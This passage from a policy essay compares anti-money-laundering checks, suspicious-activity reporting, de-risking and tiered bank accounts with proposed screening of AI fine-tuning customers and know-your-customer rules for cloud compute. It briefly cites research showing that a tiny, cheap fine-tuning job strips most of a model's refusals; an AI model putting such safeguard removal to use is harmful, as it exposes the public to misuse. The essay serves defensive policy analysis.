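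The figures for money seized or confiscated are also less reliable than they look. UNODC had seizure figures from only 38 countries, and more than 80% of the money came from North America. Europol received figures on seizures from 21 offices and on confiscation from only 15. It calculated an average without the highest and lowest values and scaled the result up to the whole EU. But the highest value alone was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion each year, far more than the €2.4 billion that Europol estimated for all member states. Europol may have had good reason to leave it out, since one enormous case can distort an average, but including it would have raised the share seized to at least 4%.

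Under every version of the estimate, criminals keep well over 90% of their income, so the rules still do poorly as a way of recovering money. But given these caveats, the difference between 0.1% and 1.1% is very weak evidence of how well the rules work in different places.

### Recoveries since then

Newer official figures mostly show authorities seizing more criminal assets. Dutch prosecutors seized a record €433 million in 2025, up from nearly €410 million in 2024 and just over €360 million in 2023, according to NL Times' *Dutch Public Prosecution Service seized record €433 million in criminal assets* (2026). Across the EU, member states seized about €8.2 billion in 2020 and 2021 together, according to Europol's *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023), as reported in *Europol: Money Laundering at the Heart of a Multi-Billion EU Criminal Economy* by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists.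 That averages €4.1 billion a year, 70% more than Europol's estimate for 2010–14, though some of the increase may come from the odd way Europol calculated the earlier average.

Britain's Home Office reported more than £200 million in confiscated assets for 2023/24. Maslen (2024), in *The financial returns from anti-corruption and anti-money laundering initiatives*, compares this with the £872 million that the National Crime Agency spent that year, though the agency also does much other work. Kambo (2026), in *Increasing asset recovery shows investment in tackling dirty money pays off*, argues that Britain's rising recoveries justify more spending on enforcement.

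Maslen compares FinCEN's $223 million budget with $7.7 billion in assets seized in the United States in 2022. But the $7.7 billion appears to be Judge and Kashyap's figure for three years of criminal cases at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Those cases produced only $225 million in final forfeitures. The comparison also leaves out what banks spent.

There is no sign of a change large enough to overturn Pol's calculations. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, an international group of public authorities, banks and researchers, reached much the same view after its October 2026 summit. Its *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) describes compliance spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, small recorded confiscations and a preventive effect that nobody measures.

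### Why recovered money is a poor measure

Judge and Kashyap argue that the amount of criminal money captured can be actively misleading as a measure of how well the rules work. If the rules led most people to give up on profitable crime, the authorities would recover very little because there would be little to recover. If the rules failed completely, criminals would move vast sums and police might seize a lot of money by luck. The share of criminal money captured is a somewhat better measure, but it still leaves out any crime that the rules prevent.

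The illegal drug trade shows that a seizure rate can be a poor measure of how much crime enforcement prevents. UNODC compared the 0.2% of laundered money that authorities seize with the more than 20% of illicit opiates and more than 40% of cocaine they seize worldwide, and asked whether launderers were really so much smarter than traffickers. Yet cocaine was an $85 billion retail market in 2009. Traffickers can replace a lost shipment fairly cheaply, so even a high seizure rate may not reduce the trade much. Similarly, anti-money-laundering rules could prevent a lot of crime despite a low seizure rate if the fear of losing money, or of being traced through it, changed people's behaviour.

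It is unclear whether anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime. The usual theory is that fewer people would commit profitable crimes if they couldn't safely keep the proceeds. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, points out that if large fortunes become hard to hide, the same amount of crime might instead be spread among more criminals, each with less to hide. Small offenders who spend their earnings in cash have little need for a bank.

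AML rules also give investigators records, and UNODC considers this the rules' main purpose. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and suspicious activity. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed more than 5,000 staff at six agencies about their use of these reports from 2015 to 2018. Judge and Kashyap report that most respondents at every agency had used them to start or assist new investigations, and that 72% had used them in existing ones.

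According to the IRS, more than 83% of the criminal investigations it recommended for prosecution over three years had a main suspect who appeared in a bank's report. This doesn't show that investigators solved the cases because of the reports. Congress has not raised the $10,000 reporting threshold since 1970, so inflation has made far more ordinary transactions reportable, and people who run cash businesses may appear in the reports whether or not they are criminals. It would help to compare the IRS figure with how often similar people who were never suspected appear in the reports.

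Anti-money-laundering rules probably help investigators. Levi and Reuter (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Money Laundering* and found that the rules help investigation and prosecution, but they also found weak evidence that the rules had not greatly reduced crime. Both can be true if the records kept under the rules mainly help to convict people who are soon replaced.

Banks' checks seem most useful when a government can tell them whom to look for, because finding a named person's account is much easier than working out which of millions of customers are criminals. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies sanctioned named officials and oligarchs, and by March 2023 they had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets. That is about 19 times what Pol thinks authorities recover from criminals in a year. However, freezing assets isn't the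 same as confiscating them, and banks' AML systems were only one of the tools involved.

### Unclear goals and missing data

Measuring whether anti-money-laundering (AML) rules work requires knowing what they are for. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) describes asking policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors around the EU what the rules were meant to achieve. Some said the goal was to reduce money laundering. Others said it was to reduce crime in general, fight drug crime or tax evasion, confiscate assets, or comply with FATF's standards. A country could comply very well with FATF's standards and still do badly on all the other goals.

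The goals of anti-money-laundering rules have also multiplied. American law first required records for tax and criminal investigations in 1970, then expanded to target the drug trade in the 1980s and terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks. Judge and Kashyap say this expansion has largely gone in one direction. Levi suspects the rules appeal to politicians partly because their goals are vague, so people with very different aims can support them.

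Even if everyone agreed that the goal was to reduce laundering, progress would be hard to judge because nobody has a reliable measure of how much there is. Researchers disagree about what to count. A narrow definition covers only active attempts to disguise where money came from, while some countries' laws also count a burglar who puts stolen cash in an account under their own name. FATF tried from 1996 to 2000 to produce a well-documented global estimate and failed, partly because of this disagreement and partly because it couldn't find data it trusted. The widely repeated global totals are therefore a weak basis for judging the rules, and Levi found no evidence that anyone uses them as a baseline for measuring success.

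Officials tend to count anti-laundering activity rather than measure how much crime it prevents. FATF's evaluators ask countries for the number of reports of suspicious transactions, prosecutions and confiscations, and assume that these prevent crime. Levi notes that a country can please the evaluators by charging more criminals with laundering the proceeds of their own crimes, which raises the number of laundering cases without necessarily affecting crime.

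Reports of suspicious activity are just as hard to interpret. American firms filed just over 60,000 in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. As Ferwerda explains, a rise in reports could mean that laundering has increased, that better detection is driving it away, or that banks have changed how they look for it. Banks may also report harmless customers to protect themselves from fines, which totalled $36 billion worldwide from 2008 to 2019.

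Ferwerda tried to do a cost-benefit analysis. No EU country had figures for every component, so the analysis combined data from all 27 members into a hypothetical country of 10 million people. Its annual public costs included about €0.9 million for policymaking, €2.9 million for the unit that receives banks' reports, €14.3 million for supervision, €1.4 million for police and prosecutors and €0.4 million for courts. The total was about €20 million, or €2 per person, excluding prisons. These estimates are very uncertain. The one for supervision alone ranges from €0.3 million to €112 million.

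If those figures are roughly right, banks pay most of the cost of the rules and governments pay little. That may help explain why governments have so readily expanded the rules without checking whether they are worth it.

### Comparing stricter and looser rules

A better test would compare crime in similar places with stricter and looser rules, or in the same place before and after the rules changed. Few good comparisons exist, partly because researchers often can't tell how strictly a country enforces its laws. *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?* (Nershi, 2020) therefore uses cryptocurrency transactions as a new source of data.

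Economists have compared types of enforcement in laboratory markets, where they can change one rule at a time. Illicit trade fell by nearly 32% when enforcement targeted sales, and by much less when it seized laundered profits. This supports sceptics of anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, but the experiment leaves out much of what those rules are for. Outside the laboratory, police can use bank records to find sellers, so the two kinds of enforcement aren't really alternatives.

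A rougher comparison comes from the United States, where banking regulators closely supervise banks' AML compliance, while the IRS supervises money services businesses, such as firms that transfer cash abroad, much less effectively. Judge and Kashyap report that banks invest more in compliance and seem to comply better. They also say that closer scrutiny of banks gave launderers a reason to move their money elsewhere, which is why Congress extended the rules to other businesses in 1994. The comparison suggests that supervision changes what firms do, but it doesn't show that total laundering fell.

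In 2013 FinCEN clarified that existing AML duties applied to firms dealing in virtual currencies, but compliance seems to have stayed low for years, probably because FinCEN did little to enforce them. A before-and-after study of the 2013 guidance would therefore mostly measure the effect of announcing the duties rather than the effect of firms complying with them.

In 2009 the IRS offered reduced penalties to US taxpayers who disclosed secret offshore accounts. More than 100,000 people eventually came forward through this and related schemes, and paid more than $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties. AML rules had failed to find these people for years, but they must have feared being caught eventually, or few would have volunteered to pay. The episode doesn't show how much of that fear came from AML rules rather than from leaks, prosecutions or pressure on Swiss banks.

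### How much deterrence would be enough

Because nobody has measured how much crime the rules prevent, it helps to ask how much they would have to prevent to justify their cost. Let the break-even reduction be the smallest fall in crime that would pay for compliance:

break-even reduction = compliance cost ÷ (criminal proceeds × harm per dollar of proceeds)

UNODC estimated that drug use costs society about twice what criminals earn from drugs, through illness, lost work and further crime. If every kind of crime did two dollars of harm for each dollar earned, Pol's figures would give 5% ($300 billion ÷ ($3 trillion × 2)). At one dollar of harm per dollar earned, the result would be 10%. Theft may do less net harm than one dollar per dollar earned, since it mostly moves money from one person to another, while violent crimes may do far more.

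A 5% fall in crime would be impossible to detect in the existing data, because UNODC's range for criminal proceeds, 2.3% to 5.5% of world output, is many times wider than the effect. Levi and Reuter's weak evidence against a major effect doesn't rule out a 5% fall either.

This makes Pol's conclusion less secure than the large numbers make it seem. Pol shows convincingly that AML rules are an extremely expensive way to recover criminal money, but not that they prevent too little crime to be worth the cost. Defenders of the rules haven't shown that they prevent enough, though, and after more than 30 years of spending on this scale, it is reasonable to expect better evidence from them. The calculation also leaves out lost privacy and harm to honest customers, which would raise the break-even point.

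### What carries over to fine-tuning

An AI company that screened its customers would also be tempted to count activity. It could report how many applicants it had refused, but not what share of malicious applicants it had stopped. A high number of refusals might mean that the checks were working, that more criminals were applying, or that staff were rejecting honest people.

The lesson about goals also applies to screening fine-tuning customers. If a provider or regulator wants to stop people from building biological weapons, it should state that goal and judge the checks by it. Later adding fraud, copyright and unpaid taxes, roughly the way AML rules expanded, would make the scheme more expensive and much harder to evaluate.

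Identity checks would probably work best against people already known to be a risk, as they did with sanctioned Russians. To use the checks this way for fine-tuning, companies would have to share the names of customers they had banned.

Like AML rules, customer screening also seems likely to push some offenders toward places with weaker controls, and this displacement may be worse for AI. UNODC warns that an AML system is only as strong as its weakest link. But a launderer with $50 million usually has to return to a bank or another regulated business eventually to spend it, while someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own machine never has to return to a provider.

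The most important practical difference between banks and fine-tuning providers is that banks see more of what each customer does. A bank can watch a customer's payments for years, learn what is normal and notice a change. If each suspicious payment independently had a 2% chance of triggering an alert, a launderer who made 100 payments would have an 87% chance of triggering at least one. At the same rate, someone who needed only one training job would have a 2% chance of triggering an alert. Only a provider that continues to host the finished model can monitor a customer's activity over time in a similar way.

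A fine-tuning provider can see far more in a single job than a bank can see in a single payment. A bank can't tell from a $9,000 payment what it was for, whereas a training file may contain the instructions that the customer wants the model to learn. Banks rely heavily on knowing who their customers are partly because transactions contain so little information, so a fine-tuning provider has less need to copy that reliance on identity.

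Laundering usually happens after the original crime, so a bank that notices it late can still help police recover money and arrest someone. A model provider has to act before the misuse. Its records could help investigators catch a customer before a second attack, but they can't undo the first. They would also be less of a deterrent to someone prepared to die than to a fraudster who wants to enjoy the proceeds. Terrorist financing is a closer parallel than laundering, because the bank is trying to spot money that looks legal but will fund a future attack. Judge and Kashyap note that this aim is very different from finding illegal gains, even though governments gave both jobs to the same system.

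The last difference is how often the harm occurs. Laundering happens constantly, and most cases do limited damage, so a check that misses nearly all of them achieves little unless it deters people. Catastrophic misuse of a fine-tuned model would be very rare, and preventing one case could justify decades of checks. Suppose, for illustration, that screening cost the industry $50 million a year and that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. If fine-tuning of closed models added a one-in-1,000 chance of such a catastrophe each year, the expected damage would be $1 billion a year, and screening would pay for itself by preventing 5% of it. If the added chance were one in 100,000, the expected damage would be $10 million a year, and even perfect screening would cost five times what it saved.

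Fine-tuning providers can't easily learn from experience which of those figures is closer. If the annual risk of a catastrophe without screening were one in 1,000, there would still be a 99% chance of a decade without one, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the checks worked. Banks can learn from thousands of convictions a year, but fine-tuning providers would have to rely on tests with invented customers, attempted misuse that they catch early, and estimates of how much their model adds to what a refused customer could do without it.

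## False alarms, closed accounts and people without papers in banking

Estimates of what AML rules cost mostly count what banks spend. They leave out what honest customers lose when a bank delays a payment, reports them to the authorities, closes their account or refuses to open one. Fine-tuning customers could face the same problems, so it helps to know how common they are in banking and what causes them.

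### From alert to police inquiry

Most checks on existing bank customers start with software that raises an alert when transactions match a set pattern, such as several cash deposits just under $10,000. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or investigates further. If the activity still looks suspicious, an American bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. Police and other agencies can search these reports, and they sometimes ask the bank for more information.

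The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large banks, has the most useful American figures on these steps. The institute represents such banks, so it has an interest in showing that much of the work is wasted.

| Step | Number in 2017 | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million | |
| Suspicious activity reports filed | More than 640,000 | About 4% |
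| Reports that led to a police inquiry to the bank | About 26,000, if the median bank is typical | 4% at the median bank |

On these figures, about one alert in 625 leads to a police inquiry. This is a rough estimate, because nobody followed individual alerts from start to finish. A bank can combine several alerts in one report, and its staff can report a customer without any alert. Only some of the banks kept records of police inquiries, and police can use a report without contacting the bank.

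Sellers of compliance software often say that 90 to 95% of alerts are false positives. The survey's figures are similar, implying that about 96% of alerts produce no report if each report comes from one alert. But an analyst may wrongly close an alert about a real criminal, and many reports are about honest people, so the true share of false positives is unknown. It probably isn't falling quickly. EY (2018), a consultancy that interviewed banks in Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere, found that the share of alerts that became reports had not improved since 2014.

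In a study by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, heads of national financial intelligence units said that 80 to 90% of reports had no operational value to active investigations, according to National Law Review. Their judgement covers only the reports that remain after banks have closed most of their alerts, so the figure is not a false-alarm rate for alerts.

Banks are not much better at picking out risky people than at picking out risky payments. The 19 banks classed about 2.36 million customers as high risk. At the median bank, about 6% of these customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report that year, and police followed up on 0.3%. Some of the others may have been criminals the bank missed, but most were probably honest people who had to answer extra questions because of their job, nationality or line of business.

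### What the authorities do with the reports

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators opened 11.7% of their cases that year because of a report from a bank or other business. But the main suspect appeared in at least one such report in 88.6% of all the cases they opened. So the reports seem much more useful for adding information to a case than for starting one.

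Judging by the FBI's figures, only a small share of suspicious activity reports concern people it is investigating. Across five FBI programmes, which cover terrorism, organised crime, drugs, corruption and complex fraud, about 20,000 reports named a subject of an investigation, or roughly 0.4% of the reports filed that year. Other agencies also use the reports, and an unused report may help in a case years later.

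Law enforcement agencies also leave unread most of the reports that firms must file on cash transactions above $10,000. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that firms filed about 167 million from 2014 to 2023 and that agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. If the threshold had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and firms would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year.

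The value of the reports is hard to judge because the people who use them rarely tell FinCEN what they found. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) describes a GAO finding that law enforcement agencies give FinCEN limited data on how they use the reports. FinCEN surveys users, and 91% of those who answered in 2025 found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But GAO's *Better Information Needed on Effectiveness of Federal Efforts* (2024) found that only 2 to 10% of users responded to FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022. People who find the data useful are probably more likely to answer.

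The lack of feedback also hurts banks, because they can't easily adjust their software to raise fewer useless alerts if they don't know which of their reports helped anyone.

The British National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* counts 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025. In 57,666 of them, the firm asked the agency for consent to go ahead with a transaction that might involve criminal property. The firm then normally has to wait until the agency answers or seven working days pass, and the customer may not be able to find out why the money hasn't moved.

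These requests led to 2,048 measures against assets, such as freezing an account, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. That is about one for every 28 requests. Some of the other requests must have involved criminals whom the police couldn't act against in time, but many must have delayed an ordinary house purchase or inheritance.

Suspicious activity reports can be valuable despite their low success rate. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that they had helped the authorities deny criminals £230.4 million in assets in the year ending 2023, 36% of the total.

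Banks are much better at finding suspects when the government names them, as with sanctioned Russians. In 2025 FinCEN passed on 1,065 requests from law enforcement about 6,883 people and businesses suspected of money laundering or terrorism. Financial institutions returned 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per suspect. If police asked whether a named suspect had ever trained a model, an AI company could do a similar search with little burden on its other customers.

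### Why honest banks report too much

American law forbids banks to tell customers that they have been reported, so those customers usually never find out. A bank once mistakenly reported Bob Dole, a former US Senate leader and presidential candidate. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) uses his case to introduce a mathematical model of why banks report so many innocent customers. The title refers to the fable of a boy who raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when he finally sees a wolf.

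In the model, a bank examines a payment and receives a signal that is either high, meaning suspicious, or low. The bank can report the payment but can't convey in a short report exactly how suspicious it was. If the government later uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank, but it never fines a bank for reporting an honest customer.

A low signal makes laundering less likely but doesn't rule it out. Let α be the share of payments that are laundering and δ the probability that the signal is right. The chance that a low-signal payment is laundering is then:

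β₀ = α(1 − δ) ÷ (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

Now let *I* be the chance that the government uncovers laundering that the bank hasn't reported, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. If the bank stays silent about a low-signal payment, its expected fine is β₀ × *I* × *F*. It will therefore report even payments that look clean when:

*F* > *c* ÷ (β₀ × *I*)

Suppose that 1% of payments are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering and each report costs $50. With a fine below about $890,000, the bank reports only payments with a high signal, and about 8.3% of its reports are correct. Once the fine passes that threshold, the bank reports every payment, so only 1% of its reports are correct and the government would do just as well by choosing payments at random.

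A very low fine doesn't work either, because the bank has no reason to look at payments. Takáts predicts that successful prosecutions will rise with fines at first, then fall as useless reports crowd out useful ones.

The model implies, surprisingly, that the government should reduce fines when laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm makes the government want to investigate harder, which raises *I* and lowers the fine at which banks start to report everything. Cheaper reporting has a similar effect. An AI company that could file reports automatically for almost nothing would have little reason not to report every customer who looked slightly odd.

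Takáts proposes several remedies. The government could lower fines, or promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period. It could also charge a fee for each report, so that banks have a reason to leave out the weakest ones, and return the money to the industry as a whole. The fee addresses the underlying problem that a needless report costs the bank almost nothing but wastes someone else's time.

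### Do reports really lose their value?

American data from the years around 2000 fit the model. Fines and restitution for laundering offences rose sixfold from 1996 to 2001. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But federal laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the activity was suspicious.

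The fall in prosecutions may have other explanations. After September 2001, federal agencies moved many investigators to terrorism cases. Prosecutors could also have used the reports to charge people with fraud or drug offences, which these figures wouldn't count. Takáts assumes the amount of laundering stayed about the same, but the estimates behind that assumption are very uncertain.

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) is a more careful study and found no such loss of value. It looked at Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, and compared the change in the number of reports banks filed after an inspection with the change at similar banks that supervisors hadn't inspected.

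An inspection led banks to file about 18% more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which rates every report it receives, rated about as many of the extra reports high risk as low risk, and the share of high-risk reports didn't change significantly. This suggests the banks weren't simply protecting themselves, since most of the extra reports would then have been poor ones. Nearly all of the increase came from inspections that ended in action against the bank, from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine.

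After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high risk and only 7% more that they rated low risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become better at finding risky payments, or may have wanted to look as if they had. The unit's ratings changed less than the banks' did, which gives some support to the second explanation.

The study has weaknesses, since supervisors didn't choose which banks to inspect at random, and all four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy or its financial intelligence unit, which carry out the inspections. Its findings are also compatible with Takáts, whose model predicts a loss of information only when penalties are too high. Italian penalties may have been low enough that more pressure still helped. Gara and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that fits this explanation. After the Netherlands and the United States both moved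 to risk-based reporting, reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors mostly tried to educate banks. In the United States, which relied more on harsh sanctions, only the number of reports increased.

If governments require AI companies to report suspicious customers, it would make sense to begin with inspections and modest penalties, and to have someone rate the reports from the start, because governments would learn little from just counting them.

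### Dropping customers instead of judging them

Takáts' model leaves out a real bank's option to close the account of a customer it worries about. Closing the account removes the risk of a fine and the cost of monitoring the customer. Regulators call this de-risking when banks do it to a whole class of customers without judging each one.

A bank's incentive to drop customers is much like its incentive to report too much. It bears much of the penalty for keeping a criminal but little of the harm from dropping an honest customer, so it will keep a customer only if the expected profit exceeds the cost of the checks plus the expected penalty. Suppose a small money-transfer firm earns its bank $5,000 a year and the enhanced checks cost $8,000. The bank will lose money on the firm even if it is certain that the firm is honest.

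The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking similarly found that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions, along with concerns about reputation, risk appetite and regulation. It found that the most affected customers were small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities that work in dangerous places, and foreign banks that send few payments through American ones.

Closing a money-transfer firm's account also harms the families who rely on the firm, even though they have done nothing suspicious and have no account of their own for anyone to review. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 of these firms in Britain that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which many Somali migrants used to send money to relatives in Somalia, where there were almost no banks. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of money-transfer firms said they could no longer get banking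 services, as did 45% of their agents.

Charities face delayed transfers more often than closed accounts. The Charity & Security Network, an American group that campaigns for non-profits, surveyed US charities working abroad and reported in 2017 that two-thirds had some difficulty with banks. It found that 37% had transfers delayed and 6% had an account closed. A delay can still do serious harm when the money is for food or medicine.

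Firms in Britain closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks. Banks had good reason to close some of these accounts, because criminals increasingly recruit account holders to move stolen money. When the regulator reviewed closures in 2023, banks most often said they had closed an account because it was dormant or because they were worried about financial crime. The review relied on the banks' own explanations, so it couldn't establish how many of those worries were justified.

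For contracts made from April 2026, British rules generally require a bank to give 90 days' notice and a clear reason before it closes an account. The rules make exceptions for suspected crime, so they may protect customers wrongly flagged by anti-money-laundering checks the least.

De-risking can also make it harder to catch criminals. A money-transfer firm that loses its bank account may start moving cash by courier, which banks can't monitor. This displacement affects honest customers as well as criminals.

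### People who can't prove who they are

Other people can't open an account in the first place. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. About half were children, many of whom had no birth registration. The number of people who can't meet a particular bank's requirements is probably larger, because many have an identity document but no proof of address, or have papers that a foreign bank won't accept.

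In the World Bank's 2017 survey of how people use financial services, about a fifth of adults without an account cited a lack of documents, while far more said they had too little money to need one. People could give several reasons, so dropping the document requirement would have brought in fewer than a fifth of those without accounts.

Migrants can have trouble opening bank accounts even in rich countries. EU law has entitled legal residents, including asylum seekers, to a basic payment account since 2016. But a bank must refuse an applicant if opening the account would break anti-money-laundering rules, so the right is weakest for people whose papers are unusual.

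### Accounts with lighter checks

Several countries have tried to reach people without papers by offering tiered accounts. The lowest tier requires little or no proof of identity but limits how much money can go through the account. Customers who want higher limits have to provide more documents. The table shows the lowest tier as it was first introduced in three countries, and the share of adults who had any kind of account in the World Bank's 2011 and 2021 surveys.

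| Country and year of the rules | What the customer must provide | Main limits | Adults with an account, 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2010 | Photograph and signature or thumbprint | Balance of 50,000 rupees; 10,000 rupees a month in withdrawals and transfers | 35% | 78% |
| Mexico, 2011 | Nothing | Deposits of roughly $280 a month | 27% | 49% |
| Nigeria, 2013 | Photograph and basic details, which the bank need not verify | Single deposits of 20,000 naira; balance of 200,000 naira | 30% | 45% |

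The limits are a tradeoff that suits banking well. A launderer with $1 million would need hundreds of Mexico's smallest accounts to move it within a year, and opening that many would be conspicuous, while a street trader might never reach the limit.

It is much less clear how many people got accounts because of the lighter checks. Account ownership rose in all three countries, but it also rose from 51% to 76% of adults worldwide over the same period, and the gains in Mexico and Nigeria were smaller than the worldwide gain. Their tiers may still have helped some people who would otherwise have had no account, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

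India's gain was far larger than the world's, though tiered checks were probably not the main reason. From 2014 the government ran a huge campaign to open basic accounts and paid benefits into them. It had also issued digital identity numbers to most of the population, which solved much of the problem by letting new customers pass an ordinary identity check. Many people still had little use for an account. About a third of Indian account holders had an inactive one in 2021.

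In December 2023, Nigeria's central bank ordered banks to link even the lowest tier of accounts to a bank verification number or national identity number. From March 2024, banks had to freeze accounts without either number. The change should make fraud harder, but it also closed the lowest tier to people without identification.

FATF's 2025 changes in favour of simplified checks should make it easier for other countries to try tiered checks. A bank that follows the rules can now point to an international standard when it asks a poor customer for fewer documents. But the changes don't make low-balance customers profitable or remove the penalties for missing a criminal. Unless supervisors also object when banks refuse customers needlessly, many banks will probably still find it safer to ask everyone for full documentation.

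### What a limit would have to limit

A fine-tuning service could also offer a basic tier to people who lack the required papers, such as a student in a country whose documents the provider doesn't accept. It would be hard, though, to find a limit that serves the same purpose as a bank's cap on deposits.

A small bank account can hold only a small amount of criminal money, but limits on spending or dataset size wouldn't limit the misuse of fine-tuning in the same way. Qi and colleagues showed that a tiny, very cheap training job can remove most of a model's refusals.

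Limiting which model the customer can train would work better. The provider could let anyone fine-tune a model no more capable than those already free to download, and keep the trained weights on its own machines. A student without a passport could then do much useful work, and a malicious customer would gain little they couldn't get elsewhere.

People who need the most capable models would still have to show who they are, but the provider could accept other evidence, such as confirmation from a university or an established research group. It would have to pay someone to review that evidence. Each small customer brings in little revenue, so a provider that faced heavy penalties for mistakes would have the same reason as a bank to refuse them all.

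## Know-your-customer rules for rented computing power

No AI company screens people who fine-tune an open-weight model on their own, but most of them would have to rent the hardware, and the company that rents it out could check them instead. Since 2021 the US government has tried several ways to make these companies learn more about their customers, mainly to stop foreign hackers and Chinese AI developers from using American chips.

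### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. The checks would fall mainly to cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The measure would be the total number of arithmetic operations that a customer's chips could perform:

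total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they have the figures they need.

Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold for customer checks at the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models. Only a handful of models had needed that much. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so anyone above the threshold could presumably afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods might produce a dangerous model with less computing power.

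A provider can't always tell in advance how much computing power a customer will use. Egan and Heim therefore proposed issuing warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and blocking further access for any customer who reached it without completing the checks. They expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less or far more than the threshold, and orders large enough to reach it usually go through a sales team.

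A customer above the threshold would provide its registration documents, the names of its directors, and the names, nationalities and home addresses of its beneficial owners. The provider would check these against government registers and ask in general terms what the computing power was for. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, for example if a customer who had planned only to run a finished model seemed to be training a new one.

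The provider would keep records of whom it had accepted and refused, and would tell the government about customers who matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs could include being on a sanctions list, close ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for much more computing power than the leading models require.

### Why renting is easier to control than selling

The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2023, but Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips through the cloud. A House bill proposed that July would have banned such rentals altogether. Egan and Heim wanted to close the gap without a ban, which they thought would take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to build up its own supply.

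They also argued that rentals give a government finer control than sales. Nobody can recall an exported chip or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a powerful cluster. A rented chip stays with the provider, who can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any time.

### Costs, privacy and evasion

Egan and Heim expected the costs to be low because the scheme would affect few customers, and the providers would mostly be very large companies. That was reasonable in 2023. But they noted that the computing power used for training was doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would cover more companies each year. Raising the threshold would keep costs down, but would exempt models that had counted as frontier models shortly before.

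The scheme would not require providers to look at a customer's code or data, since they can apply the threshold using chip-hours alone. This protects trade secrets but makes the customer's stated purpose hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, designed so that they can't see what the customer is doing. Egan and Heim hoped that how a customer's chips were connected would help distinguish training from other uses.

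Egan and Heim worried more about evasion. An AI developer could divide a project between accounts or providers, just as bank customers split cash deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists, but competition law might restrict such sharing. Egan and Heim suggested a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

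Shell companies could also hide who was behind an order. Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would help. FinCEN exempted American companies from it in March 2025. The mystery-shopping tests suggest that such a register would have been unreliable anyway if nobody checked what companies reported.

They also expected the scheme to need real penalties. American regulators did little to enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was poor. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, banks filed many more reports, though customers also became more evasive.

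Egan and Heim acknowledged that their scheme would miss some dangerous models. Some specialised models that raised concerns about biochemical weapons needed little computing power, but lowering the threshold to include every model would produce too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry. They left the risks from models below the threshold to other safeguards.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

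President Trump's executive order of 19 January 2021 provided a legal basis for checks on cloud customers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers. The order responded to hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could identify them. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI also called for reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It initially set the threshold for these models at 10²⁶ operations.

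On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department published a proposed rule to carry out both orders. According to Nover's *Enter the cloud wars*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo explained that the government couldn't have "non-state actors or China" training models on American cloud services.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) had three main parts.

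- **Customer identification.** Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and verify the identity of the customer and any beneficial owners. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.
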